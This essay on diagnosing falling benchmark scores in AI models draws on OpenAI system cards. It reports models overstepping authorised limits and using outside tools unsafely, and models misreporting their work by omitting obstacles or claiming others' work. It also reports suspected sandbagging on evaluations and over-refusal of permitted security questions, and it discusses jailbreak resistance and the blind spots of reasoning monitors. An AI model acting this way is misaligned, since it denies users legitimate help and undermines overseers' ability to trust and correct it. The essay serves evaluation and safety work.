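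OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by what the user wanted and what the model did wrong, and people reviewed the groups. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which changes it could make to the code, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. These regressions are specific enough for engineers to write new training examples or clearer instructions, but they wouldn't justify withholding the model. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about the risk of using GPT-5.5 inside the company, since outside customers use it differently.

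The equal rates of severe misbehaviour are only weak evidence that it didn't become more common. A rate of 0.01% would mean five cases in 50,000 replays, too few to rule out a doubling. The monitor can also underrate kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. When OpenAI removed a known category from those instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of severity 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. New kinds of severe misbehaviour could therefore be among the cases rated 2, most of which people at OpenAI didn't review. OpenAI is developing further stages of monitoring to flag unusual cases like these for its staff.

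The card also reports declines that manual checking confirmed. OpenAI tests whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can identify what influenced the model's answer. In one test, a health question includes the patient's guess at the diagnosis. GPT-5.5 discussed the guess cautiously in its reasoning and didn't cite it as evidence, yet became more likely to give it as the final answer. OpenAI concluded that the model's reasoning had become a less faithful account of how it reached its answers.

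In a related test, the monitor raised more false alarms. When the model considered the correct answer but rejected it, the monitor treated that answer as the one the model had chosen. Rewriting the monitor's instructions helped only a little. OpenAI counted this as a real regression too, even though the monitor made the mistakes, because the test measures how well a monitor can follow the model. By contrast, the grader's mistakes about translation were not evidence of whether GPT-5.5 produces hateful content.

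### Jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2

On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked that Astra resisted jailbreaks testers had found in earlier rounds of testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says it "adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests" after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both models were less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. Adversarial testing found the problem before release, and OpenAI released the models after changing them.

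A stricter refusal boundary can compensate for a model's lost resistance to attacks, but it does not restore that resistance. The boundary determines which requests the model refuses when it interprets them correctly, while resistance determines whether an attacker can get a forbidden request past the model. With a stricter boundary, the model may refuse a disguised request that it only partly recognises, but it will also refuse more legitimate requests that resemble attacks.

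Suppose the old version of a model refuses 90% of jailbreak attempts and 2% of permitted security questions. A new version refuses only 75% of the attempts. The developer makes it stricter, and it again refuses 90% of the attempts, but it now also refuses 8% of the permitted questions. A jailbreak test would show a full recovery, even though the model refuses security researchers' permitted questions four times as often as the old version did. A developer who fixes a regression this way therefore also needs to test a sample of permitted requests to measure how often the model refuses them.

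According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that both GPT-6.2 models are less helpful than GPT-6 Astra with permitted cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions because the new models are better at attacking software, so their weaker jailbreak resistance may not be the main reason for the drop. In one test on known flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Jailbreaks that succeed at the same rate are more dangerous in a more capable model, so a developer might want stricter refusals even if resistance had not changed.

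OpenAI released both GPT-6.2 models with another regression, whose cause it was still investigating. When the models reported on their work, they more often left out obstacles they had met. Two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over related problems. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, that model described its own actions less reliably and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, even using outside tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI found it hard to fix this without making the model give up too easily. OpenAI may have been stricter about GPT-6.1 because a model that takes unauthorised actions can do damage before anyone reads its report.

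Some of the changes in GPT-6.2's scores may not reflect changes in ability. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and he suspects that it noticed it was being evaluated and held back, deliberately or not. The tests could also measure different skills. His explanation remains a guess until someone compares the model's answers when it is and isn't aware of being tested.

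### An order of checks

These cases suggest that a developer investigating a lower score should start with explanations that are quick to test and, if confirmed, would make further work pointless. Lost ability should be considered last. In a hypothetical example, a model's score on 1,000 questions falls from 900 to 820, with 120 answers changing from right to wrong (negative flips) and 40 from wrong to right (positive flips).

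| Possible cause | What the developer does and finds | Net loss still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Grader or policy | Reads the flipped answers. The grader was wrong about 50 of the losses and 5 of the gains | 35 |
| Random variation | Runs the old version twice and finds about 25 flips in each direction | 35 |
| Test composition | Sorts the losses by type of question. One type accounts for 30 of them and makes up 20% of the test but 2% of real use | 35 |
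| Serving faults | Runs the new version again on a server known to work, which recovers 5 answers | 30 |
| Changed habit | Asks the new version to show its working, which recovers 25 answers | 5 |
| Lost ability | Tests the remaining type of question with new cases | 5 or fewer |

The developer should read the answers before running a significance test, because the test can't detect errors in the grader's labels. With enough cases, the translation requests in GPT-5.5's hate test would have made a nonexistent regression look highly significant. The developer should read the positive flips as well as the negative ones, since correcting only the grading mistakes that hurt the new version would make it look better than it is.

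After the correction, 70 negative flips and 35 positive ones remain. Two runs of the old version differ by about 25 flips in each direction, so many of these flips are probably noise, but noise doesn't explain why twice as many are negative as positive (McNemar's test, *p* ≈ 0.0006). If the flips had been balanced, the developer could have stopped here, unless the losses were concentrated in an important category.

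The mix of questions in a test affects how its results should be interpreted. The new version does 15 points worse on one type of question and about 0.6 points worse on the rest. Its overall score falls by 3.5 points on the test, but by about 0.9 points when the question types are weighted by real use. The developer should also check whether the test omits whole classes of cases, as the GPT-4 test omitted composite numbers. Adding them can show that a model has changed its default answer.

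The serving check requires running exactly the same model in two places. It should come before any study of the model's behavior, since a faulty server can make a sound model look careless. Bugs in the software around the model can have the same effect, as one did when it made Claude seem forgetful in Claude Code. If the model scores well on the developer's own server but users still complain, the developer needs to test the live product, including long and interrupted sessions.

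A developer can separate a model's habits from its ability by changing the prompt, the output format or the amount of reasoning and checking whether the right answers return. Refusing is one such habit, and it can lower a score even when the model is able to answer. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reports two scores for GPT-5.5, one as measured and one that counts every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success. The model's true ability should lie between the two, unless it also withholds correct answers in some other way.

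If none of these changes brings the correct answers back, the remaining explanation is that the model has lost ability. This is hard to prove, because an untried prompt might still work. In the example, five answers out of 1,000 are too few to distinguish from chance, and the developer would need to test new questions of the same type to learn more. The eight-point fall therefore reflects at most a small loss of ability, and the rest came from problems with the grader, server and prompt that need fixing.

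A decline can have more than one cause, so explaining part of it doesn't justify dismissing the rest. The GPT-4 test contained only primes, which explains part of the measured decline, but the June version still did worse on a test that balanced primes and composites. A developer who stops at the first plausible explanation will tend to settle on one that favors the new model, because grader errors and random variation come first in the order of checks.

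This order suits cases where a score has fallen and there is time to investigate. When users report a decline that the tests don't show, it makes more sense to check the live servers first, then ask what the tests leave out or the grader fails to measure. When the failure could cause serious harm, the developer should restore the old version or restrict the new one before looking for the cause. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, restoring the old version four days before publishing its full explanation.
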